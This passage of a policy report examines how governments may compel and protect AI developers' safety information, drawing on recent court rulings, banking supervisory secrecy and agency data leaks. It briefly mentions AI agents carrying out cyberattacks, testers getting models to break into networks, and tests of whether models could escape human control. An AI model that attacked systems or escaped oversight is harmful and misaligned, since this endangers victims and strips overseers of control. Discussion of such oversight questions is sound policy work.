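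The first important ruling on an AI disclosure law came in March 2026. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data covering at least 12 topics, such as where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted work. xAI asked federal judge Jesus Bernal to suspend the law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Bernal distinguished duties to disclose information to the public from duties to report it to the government, and said that public disclosure duties generally face strict scrutiny unless they concern commercial speech. He thought AB 2013 probably does concern commercial speech, because customers could use the summaries to compare products. He refused to suspend the law, but MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reported that he also wrote that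 xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning. xAI has appealed.

A duty to report facts confidentially to a regulator is therefore easier to defend than a duty to publish opinions. The company can list its tests, dates and scores without taking a political position or addressing the public. A law that required it to publish its views on whether its model was politically neutral would look much more like AB 587.

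The quarterly summaries of internal risk that California requires are a harder case, because they involve judgement and because a rule about products on the market does not easily cover a model that nobody can buy. But the state could reply that whether a model can help someone build a weapon is a technical question rather than an ideological one. That argument should hold as long as officials ask what the company tested and found.

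The Supreme Court may change these limits. Drug companies have asked it to hear the Oregon case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*, and to decide when courts should apply only intermediate scrutiny to a reporting requirement (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*, 2026). In June the justices asked the federal government for its views (Moreno, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, 2026).

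### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency safety data so it could sell its pesticides, and the company objected when the agency planned to publish some of the data and use it to assess rivals' products.

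The Court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data:

- Before October 1972, the law made no clear promise of secrecy, so Monsanto was not entitled to compensation.
- From 1972 to 1978, the law promised to protect data that a company had marked as a trade secret. If the agency broke that promise, it could owe Monsanto money.
- After 1978, the law said openly how the agency could use and disclose the data. Monsanto had submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell, so it had no claim.

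Even where Monsanto was entitled to compensation, it could not use the Fifth Amendment to block the disclosure and had to sue for the money afterwards. A government whose officials read a developer's secrets but keep them confidential is unlikely to owe the developer compensation. A legislature that might later want to publish the material should say so before companies submit it.

AI developers could argue that the post-1978 rule does not apply to them, because most AI laws offer no licence in exchange for the information. In 2002, a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument from cigarette companies and struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish their ingredient lists. Massachusetts had argued that companies accepted publication by choosing to sell there.

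The Ninth Circuit rejected drug companies' challenge to an Oregon law that lets the state publish their trade secrets if the public interest requires it. By December 2023, manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets in their reports, and Oregon had never published one. The ruling addressed the law as a whole, so a company might still have a claim if the state did publish one of its secrets.

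A developer also has to explain exactly what is secret. Bernal rejected xAI's property claim at this stage because the company had described the AI industry in general rather than what was distinctive about its own datasets. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". To win, xAI may have to tell the court more about its data than it wanted to tell the public, although courts can seal such evidence.

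### The Media Matters case

A demand can satisfy *Morton Salt* and still be unlawful if officials sent it to punish someone for speaking. The clearest recent example involves Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog group that reported in November 2023 that advertisements on Musk's social network X had appeared beside antisemitic posts. X sued Media Matters, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded the group's records, but courts blocked both demands.

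On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a 16-page investigative demand for 20 categories of information, including the group's budgets, its method of evaluating news sources and documents about 13 other organisations. The FTC was investigating whether advertisers and others had colluded in boycotts. Media Matters sued, and in August a federal judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, blocked the demand.

The FTC asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to lift the block while it appealed. In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), two of the three judges voted to leave the block in place. To prove retaliation, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that officials did something that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech caused their action. The two judges found enough evidence of all three. They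 pointed to the breadth of the demand and to the FTC's failure to meet a legal requirement to name the suspected violation. They also cited remarks about "the radical left" that Ferguson made before he became chairman, and his hiring of three people who had publicly attacked Media Matters.

Judge Justin Walker dissented, pointing out that the FTC had 17 demands outstanding in the same investigation and that no decision-maker at the agency had mentioned Media Matters before it began. He also argued that officials often say what they will investigate and then do it. Lina Khan, for example, had repeatedly criticised Facebook by name before she led the FTC. The majority stressed that its decision was preliminary, that the facts were unusual, and that the FTC might yet show it would have sent the demand anyway.

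The ruling also let Media Matters challenge the demand in court without waiting for the FTC to sue. Companies must normally wait, but the majority made an exception because the demand was already harming Media Matters. Other groups had stopped working with it, and its staff were avoiding some stories about the FTC.

The case never reached a final judgment. On 13 April 2026 a panel of the same court "tore into" the FTC's lawyer (Dreid, 2026, *DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe*). Three days later the FTC withdrew the demand, along with similar ones to NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news outlets, and the Global Disinformation Index. It said a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. Media Matters dropped its lawsuit on 4 May after the FTC agreed never to send it a substantially similar demand (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2025, *Andrew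 Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair*).

An AI developer could bring the same kind of claim if it criticised the government's AI policy and then received a sweeping demand, but the claim would probably be harder to prove. The FTC had an obvious reason to question OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents' cyberattacks. Safety tests are also less central to what the First Amendment protects than a reporter's files.

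### Presidential control of the FTC

The FTC was meant to be partly independent of the president. Its founding law let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction was unconstitutional. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners.

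Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who use executive power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. In his view, an agency independent of the president may simply become more obedient to Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the ruling unsettled more than a century of law and practice.

The decision changes who can choose to send a demand, but not the tests for whether a demand is valid. A president can now dismiss a commissioner who refuses to vote for an investigation of a political opponent, or one who insists on investigating a favoured company. The commission may therefore send too few demands to developers the White House favours and too many to its critics.

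The public may also lose warnings from minority-party commissioners. Ferguson and Holyoak were in the minority party when they published their objections to the AI partnerships report. By the time the FTC approved its chatbot study, it had no Democratic commissioners who could have done the same.

But the old protection did not stop the FTC from sending its demand to Media Matters while it was still law. CAISI and the rest of the Commerce Department have always answered to the president, and so would the Under Secretary that the FRONTIER Act proposes. The ruling does not affect California's elected attorney general or the European Commission. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day, the Court also kept the protections for governors of the Federal Reserve, so bank supervisors there are more secure than FTC commissioners.

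The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says that similar protections at dozens of agencies are now on "precarious legal footing". The effect on ordinary staff is less clear. Gillian Metzger, a law professor quoted by the ABA Journal, called the majority's language "exceptionally broad" and noted that it made no exception for civil service protections. If analysts and examiners lost those protections too, they might hesitate to report findings that the White House did not want.

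Congress could respond without restoring the old rule. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a supermajority of commissioners to approve an agency's actions. If both parties had seats on the commission, the minority party would have some control over investigations, but it could also block a justified one.

### The risk of political misuse

Critics of broad information powers come from both left and right. NewsGuard (2026) alleged in its lawsuit that Ferguson meant to use the FTC's "tremendous array of investigative tools" to make online publishers obey him. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* describes the boycott investigation as partisan and retributive. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favours free markets, objects to compelled disclosure more generally, arguing that disclosure laws often invade privacy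 and can seize trade secrets without payment.

The burden of complying with a demand can itself be a punishment. NewsGuard says it gave the FTC more than 41,000 pages and took part in at least ten working sessions before suing. The FTC withdrew its demand almost eleven months after issuing it, but NewsGuard could not recover the time it had spent.

Defenders can point out that the courts stopped the FTC. Media Matters won its first ruling within three months, and the FTC eventually dropped all three demands. A legal duty to state a narrow purpose also helped, because the judges treated the missing explanation as evidence of a pretext. The FTC maintained in its *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that it was investigating unlawful collusion. If an agency could never question an organisation with political views, it would be unable to enforce the law against it.

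Standing reports are harder to misuse than individual demands because every company above the threshold must answer the same questions. In a 6(b) study, the FTC can choose up to nine companies to question without White House clearance. Congress could require an agency to report each year how many demands it sent, to whom and why, which would make a pattern of misuse easier to see.

Court review protects a company less if the company is afraid to go to court. Media Matters had little to gain from good relations with the administration, but a developer that wants government contracts, or needs officials to approve its next model, may hand over the documents even if it thinks it would win.

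### A demand for safety-test results

Suppose that in 2027 the FTC sends five frontier developers a 6(b) order. The order requires them to submit the results of every internal test since January 2026 of whether their models, including those never released, could carry out cyberattacks or escape human control.

The order would probably pass the *Morton Salt* test because Section 6(b) covers a company's practices and the order specifies the tests and dates. A developer would have a better objection if the FTC asked for "all documents relating to safety", which could include most of the company's email. Even then, a judge would expect the developer to have offered something narrower, such as summaries of every test and full logs for a sample.

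*Patel* should not be a serious obstacle. The government has to sue to collect the daily penalty, so the developer would get a court hearing before having to pay.

The developer would also struggle to challenge the order as compelled speech, because existing test scores are facts and the FTC would receive them in confidence. The developer would have a much stronger case if the order also required it to justify how its model answers questions about abortion or immigration.

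The FTC probably would not take a developer's property by reading its test results, but it might by publishing them. A description of how testers got a model to break into a network could be a trade secret, and the developer could go to court during the FTC's notice period to stop the agency from publishing it.

Retaliation would be difficult to show if all five companies received the same order soon after a series of cyberattacks. It would be easier to show if only one company received the order, a week after its chief executive had criticised the president, and if a White House adviser had publicly called for its punishment. The judges in the Media Matters case were willing to consider hostile remarks by people outside the FTC as evidence of the agency's motive. Since the president can now dismiss the commissioners at will, a court may find it easier to connect White House statements to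 the FTC's actions.

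## How banking keeps examination findings secret

A frontier developer that gives officials its test results will want to know who else may read them. In American banking, most of what passes between a bank and its examiners is confidential supervisory information (CSI), which the bank may not publish without permission even though it concerns the bank itself. This secrecy helps examiners get candid answers, but it also hides their work from Congress, investors and the public. All three federal banking agencies were reconsidering their rules in 2026.

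### What counts as CSI

The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (eCFR, 2020) define confidential supervisory information (CSI) to include nonpublic information that officials create or obtain while supervising, investigating or taking enforcement action against a bank, along with anything derived from it. Examination reports, supervisors' assessments, requests for documents and letters between supervisors and the bank all qualify. If a bank's board paper quotes one sentence from an examiner's letter, that part of the paper is also CSI.

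A bank's ordinary business records are not CSI while the bank holds them. In an example from the OCC (2026), the copy of a business plan on the bank's computers belongs to the bank, but the copy it sends to the OCC during an examination is confidential. A bank can therefore publish facts about itself, but not what examiners concluded from them. Final enforcement orders are an exception, because the law generally requires supervisors to publish them.

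### Why the agency owns it

Under the Federal Reserve's rule, confidential supervisory information (CSI) "remains the property of the Board" even when a bank or another agency holds it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) makes a similar claim in its current rule. Because the agency owns the information, it decides whether the bank may disclose it. A bank therefore cannot advertise an excellent rating or publish an examination report to show that the examiners were wrong.

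Ownership also supports the threat of criminal penalties. The OCC's rule refers to a federal law that punishes misuse of government property with a fine or prison. But only the Justice Department can prosecute, and in 2022 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Blaszczak* that a health agency's confidential plans for payment rates were not "property" under that law. The OCC now wants to remove the reference to the law from its rule. It says the threat has discouraged banks from making lawful disclosures and even from asking for permission to disclose. Supervisors could still fine a bank or remove an official for breaking the confidentiality rule.

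### Who may see it

A bank supervised by the Federal Reserve may share confidential supervisory information (CSI) with its directors and employees when they need it for business purposes. It may also share CSI with its affiliates, which are companies under common control, and with its lawyers and auditors. Other contractors may receive CSI if they need it for their work and promise in writing to protect it, and the bank must keep a record of what it gives them.

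Anyone else who wants CSI normally has to write to the Federal Reserve's general counsel. A private applicant must show a substantial need that outweighs the need for secrecy. Someone who wants CSI for a lawsuit must also explain why no other source would do, and must commit to obtaining a court order that keeps the material confidential. A government agency must state its legal purpose and promise not to pass the material on. But the Federal Reserve can send CSI to other bank supervisors without waiting for a request.

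The FDIC has been stricter than the other two agencies with the banks it supervises. According to the FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026), these banks typically need the FDIC's approval before disclosing its confidential information, and some of its restrictions have no equivalent at the other agencies. The FDIC had not significantly revised these rules for about 30 years.

### Secrecy in court

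The agencies' regulations describe CSI as privileged, which would normally prevent litigants from obtaining it. But *An Examination of the Bank-Examination Privilege (I)* (Presnell on Privileges, 2022) points out that only legislatures and courts, not agencies, can create a privilege. Federal judges have recognised a bank examination privilege, which belongs to the agency, so a bank cannot waive it.

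The bank examination privilege protects supervisors' opinions and recommendations, and a bank's replies to them. It usually does not cover purely factual material or documents that the bank wrote for another purpose and later gave to its supervisor, according to the National Law Review's *Does Your Outside Counsel Firm Understand Bank Examination Privilege?*. Shareholders suing a failed bank might therefore get its loan records fairly easily but struggle to get the examiner's criticism of those loans.

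A judge can override the privilege for good cause. In a 1992 case about a subpoena to the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal appeals court in Washington approved a balancing test. The judge considers how relevant the material is, whether other evidence could replace it, how serious the case is, what role the government plays in it, and whether disclosure would make officials more timid in future. An examiner's warning is therefore easier to obtain if it is the only good evidence that managers knew about a danger.

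State courts do not always follow this approach. Delaware protects CSI from discovery in any civil action and makes it inadmissible as evidence, as *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended* explains. Whether a litigant can obtain CSI or use it as evidence can therefore depend on which law the court applies.

### Legal advice and freedom of information

A company that shows its lawyers' advice to one outsider usually loses the right to withhold it from others. This would give banks a strong reason to keep internal investigations from examiners, but Congress removed most of that risk in 2006. Under section 1828(x) of title 12 of the US Code, a bank that gives privileged material to its supervisor keeps the privilege against everyone else. An examiner can therefore read a law firm's report on a bank's failures, and the bank can still withhold the report from shareholders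 who sue.

The statute does not settle whether a bank must give examiners privileged material. The agencies say their examination powers let them demand it. *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* disputes this, arguing that a general power to examine banks does not override a protection as old as attorney-client privilege.

The public can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but its Exemption 8 lets agencies withhold material related to reports on the examination, operation or condition of financial institutions. The exemption doesn't require secrecy, and supervisors can choose to disclose confidential supervisory information, as the Federal Reserve did after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The Federal Reserve's own rule lets it withhold records under an exemption only if it foresees some harm from disclosure or another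 law forbids release.

### The case for secrecy

Banking Perspectives' *Are Banking Regulators Special?* traces the secrecy of examinations to a period when rumours about banks often led to runs. A bank lends out money that its depositors can withdraw at any time, so even a sound bank can fail if enough of them panic and withdraw their money. An examiner who knew that a harsh report might start a run would have a reason to soften it. The OCC still makes this argument and adds that banks would be less open with examiners if the public might react badly to what the banks disclosed.

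*Transparency and Confidentiality* (2014) extends the argument to the data that regulators began collecting after the 2008 crisis. It warns that badly timed releases, whether through information requests, subpoenas or Congress, could upset markets and make firms reluctant to volunteer information. Examiners can get loan files whether or not the bank trusts them, so this reluctance matters most for things they cannot easily demand, such as an employee's suspicion or a manager's frank account of a mistake.

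Disclosure could also distort the findings. If a buyer agreed to purchase a bank only on the condition that its next rating improved, both companies would have a reason to press the examiners for a better rating. The OCC wants to let banks show CSI to possible buyers, but for this reason it would forbid any mention of CSI in their agreements.

### The case against it

Peter Conti-Brown, a historian of bank supervision, argues in Brookings' *The Curse of Confidential Supervisory Information* that secrecy prevents well-run banks from using good examination results to win investors' trust and deprives investors in weak banks of a warning. Other listed companies have to tell investors much more. Conti-Brown also thinks banks can fairly complain that they cannot publicly discuss a process that itself creates risks for them.

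Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the supervisors. Three writers who usually disagree about banking policy jointly argued in Open Banker that supervisors almost never have to show their work, and that this encourages complacency and capture. Tarullo argues that senior agency officials also struggle to monitor their own examiners, and that Congress and the public struggle to hold those officials to account.

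Margaret Tahyar, a banking lawyer, told the Senate that supervisors had built up a "shadow regulatory system" of private demands. Tahyar (2019) would limit confidential supervisory information (CSI) to the minimum needed to protect financial stability or a particular bank's safety.

Senator Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, has given two examples of how officials can misuse the CSI label. In a letter to the banking agencies, Hagerty (2026) recalled that the FDIC had sent banks letters telling them to "pause" or refrain from offering services involving digital assets. Because the FDIC's letters were CSI, the banks could not publish them and had less chance to challenge them in court. They became public in February 2025, after the FDIC's leadership had changed. In the other example, the head of a regional Federal Reserve Bank cited CSI in 2022 when she refused to tell a senator why a financial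 company had lost its account there. The senator's staff said she had earlier accepted that the information was not CSI.

The FDIC may have had good reasons to worry about digital assets, which were volatile and had already damaged some lenders. But an agency can usually state such reasons in public guidance, where banks and Congress can dispute them.

### What happens when findings become public

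The best evidence on the effects of disclosure comes from formal enforcement orders, which supervisors have announced publicly since about 1990. *Do Depositors Care About Enforcement Actions?* (Gilbert and Vaughan, 2001) found no unusual withdrawals after the Federal Reserve announced such orders. *The Market Reaction to the Disclosure of Supervisory Actions* (Jordan, Peek and Rosengren, 2000) found that the banks' share prices fell. The effect spread mainly to banks in the same region with similar problems, which suggests that investors were using the information sensibly.

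These studies weaken the claim that publicity regularly causes panic, but they do not show what would happen if every examination report were public. An order usually comes late, when investors may already know that a bank is in trouble, and it sets out what the bank must do to recover. Deposit insurance also gives most customers little reason to leave. SVB's customers had far less protection, and a harsh report in 2022 might have started the run several months earlier. An earlier run could still have been better, because the bank's losses on its bonds were growing.

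### Proposals to loosen the rules

The current agency leaders mostly want to make it easier for banks to share CSI. In *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, Bowman (2026) said the definition of CSI had become too broad and could shield abusive supervision. Banks may hesitate to warn one another about new kinds of fraud or cyberattack if some of the details are CSI. She said the Federal Reserve was considering a narrower definition or specific exemptions.

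The FDIC proposed its changes in June and the OCC in August. The FDIC extended its comment deadline, so both agencies took comments until 5 October 2026. The table compares the OCC's proposal with the Federal Reserve's existing rule.

| Who would receive the CSI | Federal Reserve's current rule | OCC's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lawyers and auditors | Allowed | US firms with a confidentiality agreement |
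| Other contractors | Allowed with a written agreement | US firms with a confidentiality agreement |
| Possible merger partners | Permission needed | Up to three, during good-faith talks |
| Candidates for senior executive posts | Permission needed | One at a time for each post |
| Non-profit research bodies and trade associations | Permission needed | For combined, anonymised data or a trade association's advocacy |

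The FDIC would similarly let banks share CSI with lawyers, majority shareholders, contractors and certain merger partners who sign confidentiality agreements. Hagerty would go further and let banks show CSI in confidence to members of Congress and the Treasury secretary.

Most of these changes would help banks more than the public. A bank could show a buyer a favorable report, but journalists still could not read critical ones. The main exception is that the OCC would normally release CSI on request once it was 25 years old, because by then it would reveal little about the bank's present condition and most of the people involved would have left. This would help historians, but voters would learn about supervisory failures too late to act on them.

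The OCC is also considering letting banks share CSI directly with one another. This could spread good practice, but the agency worries that banks might press each other to disclose more than they want to.

### What an AI version would need

The fear of bank runs has no close equivalent in AI. If customers leave a developer after a report criticizes its safety, the company loses revenue, but its models do not become more dangerous. A heavily indebted developer might lose its funding, but governments do not usually hide safety problems to protect a company's lenders. Embarrassment alone would therefore be a poor reason to keep a finding secret.

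Security is a better reason for secrecy, since a report on a developer's weaknesses could help attackers until they were fixed. Trade secrets also need more protection than they do in banking, because a rival could copy a training method but could do little with a bank's liquidity rating.

#### What could carry over

Banking's rule on derived documents would be useful for AI developers, since a company memo that repeats a dangerous finding can do as much damage as the original report. The distinction between a company's own records and the supervisor's copies would also be useful, because a developer should remain free to publish its own test results after giving them to officials.

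Several protections would need new legislation to cover AI developers. Exemption 8 applies only to financial institutions, and the 2006 law on privileged material only to financial regulators. Without a similar law for AI, a developer that gave officials its lawyers' account of an accident might have to give the same account to anyone suing it. Representative Moran's incident reporting bill includes a version of this protection for privileged material.

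Congress could protect the material it compels from AI developers by imposing a duty of confidentiality with clear penalties, as the EU AI Act does for officials and their experts. Claiming that the government owns the material would be a mistake. Much of it would be the developer's trade secrets, which courts already treat as the company's property, and the *Blaszczak* ruling makes it doubtful that government ownership would support a prosecution. The law should also require the government to report its own security failures. According to the FDIC, the banking agencies promised in July 2026 to tell affected banks about a serious breach of confidential supervisory information within 72 hours of discovering it.

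Developers would need more freedom to speak than banks have had. They should be able to warn victims, cloud providers and other developers about a dangerous weakness without first asking a lawyer whether the warning contains confidential supervisory information. They should also be able to show any letter from a supervisor to a court, an inspector general or the relevant committees of Congress. Otherwise an official could privately demand that a company stop its model from criticising the president, and the company would have no lawful way to reveal the demand.

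#### When findings should become public

Twenty-five years would be far too long to wait in an industry that replaces its models every few months. A better timetable would depend on what each document contained:

| Material | When to publish |
|---|---|
| Formal orders and fines | Immediately, without security details |
| Findings that require a repair | When the company has made the repair or missed the deadline |
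| Examination reports and letters | After about two years |
| Reviews of serious incidents | Within a year of the incident |
| Details that would help an attacker | When they are no longer useful to one |
| Trade secrets | When the company has disclosed them or they have lost their value |

Publishing a finding after the repair would give developers a reason to act quickly, since the public would learn of the problem and the solution together. If a company missed its deadline, officials could disclose the weakness in general terms, without the technical details. Even that would require care, because a vague statement that a company's model weights were poorly protected could attract thieves.

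Anonymous statistics would be less useful for frontier AI than for banking, because there are so few developers that readers would try to guess the company and might guess wrong. It would be fairer to name each company and publish how many open findings it had, how serious they were and how many were overdue. A similar list for banks would have shown how many of SVB's problems were still open in early 2023, and people could have asked its supervisors what they were doing about them.

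Companies would probably contest findings more vigorously if they knew the findings would be published, and examiners might respond by issuing fewer. Supervisors could reduce this problem by eventually publishing formal demands for repairs but keeping early questions and informal suggestions confidential for longer. Examiners could then raise suspicions they could not yet prove.

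## How compelled secrets are protected elsewhere and how they have leaked

The confidentiality rules for banking do not cover AI developers. A developer that gives its secrets to a federal agency relies mainly on two general laws, one that punishes officials who disclose business secrets and one that lets agencies withhold them from the public. These laws do little to stop hackers, and officials and contractors have sometimes leaked files anyway. After one large breach, several of the biggest American banks stopped sending electronic files to their supervisor.

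### Two general protections

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for a federal official to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or financial figures without legal authority. An official who does so faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and loses their job. The Act covers CAISI's staff because they are Commerce Department employees. It does not cover state employees, such as those in California's Office of Emergency Services, and it may not cover a private contractor who tests models for an agency.

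Prosecutors seldom use the Act. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page from a research group that tracks federal prosecutions, shows two cases for part of fiscal year 2026. Officials may rarely leak business secrets, or investigators may rarely identify those who do. Prosecutors can sometimes use a more specific law instead, as they did in two of the cases below.

The second protection is Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information from people who request government records. Courts used to ask whether release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in June 2019, in a case about a newspaper's request for food-stamp spending figures for individual shops. According to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, six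 of the nine justices held that information counts as confidential at least when its owner both normally and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, dissented in part and would still have required some genuine harm.

A frontier developer could easily meet this test for unpublished safety results if the agency had promised to keep them private. The Court did not decide whether information also qualifies without such a promise, so an AI reporting law should include one. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggests that the wider exemption could make some companies more willing to supply information. But journalists and researchers can no longer obtain a record by showing that its release would not hurt the company's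 competitive position.

### Six known leaks

The table lists six cases in which outsiders obtained, or may have obtained, confidential files from US regulators and other public bodies.

| Source of the files | When | What got out | How long before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC email | May 2023 to February 2025 | About 148,000 emails from more than 100 accounts | About 21 months |
| SEC filing system | 2016 | Company results, used to trade before at least 157 announcements | Staff found the flaw in 2016; the chairman heard in August 2017 |
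| Chemical-facility security tool | January 2024 | Possibly site security plans and data on 506,191 people | Up to three days |
| Tax records | 2018 to 2020 | Records of about 405,000 taxpayers | Newspaper articles from September 2020 |
| Banks' reports of suspicious transactions | October 2017 to October 2018 | About 2,100 reports | Up to a year before the leaker's arrest |
| New York Fed | 2014 | About 35 documents on bank supervision | After the recipient shared one with colleagues |

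These cases help explain how agencies lose secrets, but nobody can work out from them how often it happens. Leaks to journalists usually come to light because journalists publish them, whereas a foreign intelligence service reading an agency's email will try to stay hidden. There is also no count of agencies that held similar files for years and lost nothing.

#### Hackers

The hackers who broke into the OCC's email used a service account (one meant for software rather than a person) that had administrator privileges. Microsoft noticed unusual activity and alerted the agency on 11 February 2025, according to a letter from the OCC (2025) to bank chief executives. The OCC disabled the account the next day. The hackers had probably had access since about May 2023, according to a joint letter to the Treasury from four financial trade groups, including the Securities Industry and Financial Markets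 Association (SIFMA (2025)). The acting head of the OCC, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" in the OCC (2025) notice that it had informed Congress.

In the 2016 breach, a Ukrainian hacker bypassed the login checks on EDGAR, the SEC's system for company filings, and copied earnings figures that companies had not yet announced. The SEC (2019) alleged that traders used the figures to make at least $4.1 million. The figures were in test files, which companies could submit to check that EDGAR would process their real filings properly. Some companies had included real results in these files, although the SEC did not need them.

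SEC staff found the software flaw in 2016, fixed it and reported the incident to the Department of Homeland Security. But the agency's chairman did not learn of a possible intrusion until August 2017, when an enforcement investigation uncovered it. In *Testimony on “Oversight of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission”*, Clayton (2017) told senators that he had since ordered staff to improve how they reported such incidents to senior officials.

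The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps other federal agencies defend their networks. On 19 January 2024 it ordered them to deal with flaws in Ivanti's remote-access products. Four days later, a hacker used an Ivanti device to get into CISA's own Chemical Security Assessment Tool. Chemical plants had used the tool to report which dangerous substances they held, where their security was weak and how they planned to protect themselves.

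CISA had encrypted this information and found no evidence that the hacker had copied any of it (CISA, 2024). But the Department of Homeland Security told Congress, in a notice that Senator Charles Grassley released, that investigators could not confidently rule out theft because the tool was antiquated and they could see little of what had happened inside it (Grassley, 2025). They had also found copies of the encryption keys in the same environment, although CISA thought the hacker could not have seen them.

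Outsiders detected two of these three intrusions. Microsoft warned the OCC, and a vendor and a security researcher warned CISA. An office that collected files from frontier developers would be an attractive target because a single break-in could expose every leading company. The office might not notice the break-in on its own.

#### Insiders

Charles Littlejohn, a contractor at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), took the tax records of President Trump and thousands of the richest Americans and gave them to journalists. According to the Justice Department's *Former IRS Contractor Sentenced for Disclosing Tax Return Information to News Organizations*, he avoided detection by running broad searches to hide whose records he wanted, then uploading the results to a private website to get around the agency's controls on large transfers.

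Littlejohn received a five-year prison sentence. The IRS was slow to establish how much he had taken. It first notified 70,000 taxpayers, but by February 2025 the total had reached 405,427 (The Washington Times, 2025). In January 2026 the Treasury cancelled its contracts with his employer, Booz Allen Hamilton, according to CBS News' *Feds yank contracts with Booz Allen Hamilton after Trump tax leak*.

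The other insider was Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards, a senior adviser at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. She saved thousands of files to a flash drive that FinCEN had given her. According to the Justice Department's *Former Senior FinCEN Employee Sentenced To Six Months In Prison*, she photographed some of the reports and texted the pictures to a reporter through an encrypted app. The Hill's *Former US Treasury official sentenced to six months in prison* reported that Treasury investigators became suspicious after noticing "a pattern" of disclosures in the media.

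Many people think Edwards did the public a service. Journalists used about 2,100 of the bank reports for the FinCEN Files, an investigation into how banks move dirty money. ICIJ, the journalists' network that coordinated the project, reports in *FinCEN Files source sentenced to six months in prison* that members of Congress credited the investigation with helping to pass a major law against money laundering. Edwards's lawyer said she had already tried the official whistleblower channels. The judge accepted that she seemed to have begun as a whistleblower, but found she had leaked far more than her original concerns could explain.

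An AI agency will face the same difficulty if one of its employees believes that managers are ignoring a dangerous model. The employee needs a lawful way to take the evidence to an inspector general or Congress, and some reason to expect an answer. Otherwise the employee may see no option but to go to a reporter, and could disclose technical details that would also help an attacker.

#### Staff who move to industry

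Rohit Bansal was a bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York before he joined Goldman Sachs, where he advised a bank he had supervised. American Banker's *Goldman Agrees to Pay $50M to Settle N.Y. Fed Leak Case* reports that a friend still at the New York Fed gave him confidential documents about the bank. In September 2014, Bansal forwarded an email containing some of this information to his team, according to RTTNews' *Goldman Fined $50 Mln For NY Fed Data Theft* (2015).

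Goldman fired Bansal, but regulators also held the company responsible. It paid New York State $50 million, admitted that it had failed to supervise him and gave up some kinds of consulting work for three years, Courthouse News reported. The Federal Reserve fined it another $36.3 million in August 2016 (Grande, 2016, *Goldman's $36M Fine Turns Data Security Scrutiny Inward*). A similar penalty would suit frontier AI, because a developer could gain a great deal from a rival's test results and might hire the official who had seen them.

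### How banks reacted to the OCC breach

The OCC (2025) first publicly disclosed the breach on 26 February 2025, saying that it involved a "limited number" of email accounts and that there was no sign of any effect on the financial sector. Six weeks later, it told Congress that the hackers had reached highly sensitive information about banks' finances. Some banks learned from the press how serious the breach was. Banks regularly send the OCC assessments of their own security weaknesses, and in mid-April the agency still could not tell them whether the hackers had obtained any of those assessments.

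*Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically. Bank of America reportedly did the same. Citigroup, which was under an OCC enforcement order, changed nothing, though a source told Banking Dive that this was because it did not email classified information anyway. David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, told Robertson and colleagues that the banks' refusal signalled "a fundamental breakdown" of the agency's authority to examine them.

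Weber's description seems too strong, because OCC examiners who worked inside the banks could still see the records they needed. But the episode shows that even companies legally required to give a regulator access to their records may limit what they share if they doubt it can protect the information. Carleton Goss, a former OCC lawyer, told Sagalow (2025) that the banks' position was not "crazy", because they had promised others to keep some of this information confidential. The OCC added to the confusion. SIFMA and the other trade groups complained that some examiners still expected banks to submit files through the usual channels while headquarters was investigating the breach.

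Frontier developers could go further than the banks did. Much of what they show CAISI and UK AISI is shared voluntarily, so after a serious leak they could lawfully stop sharing it altogether.

### Safeguards and their costs

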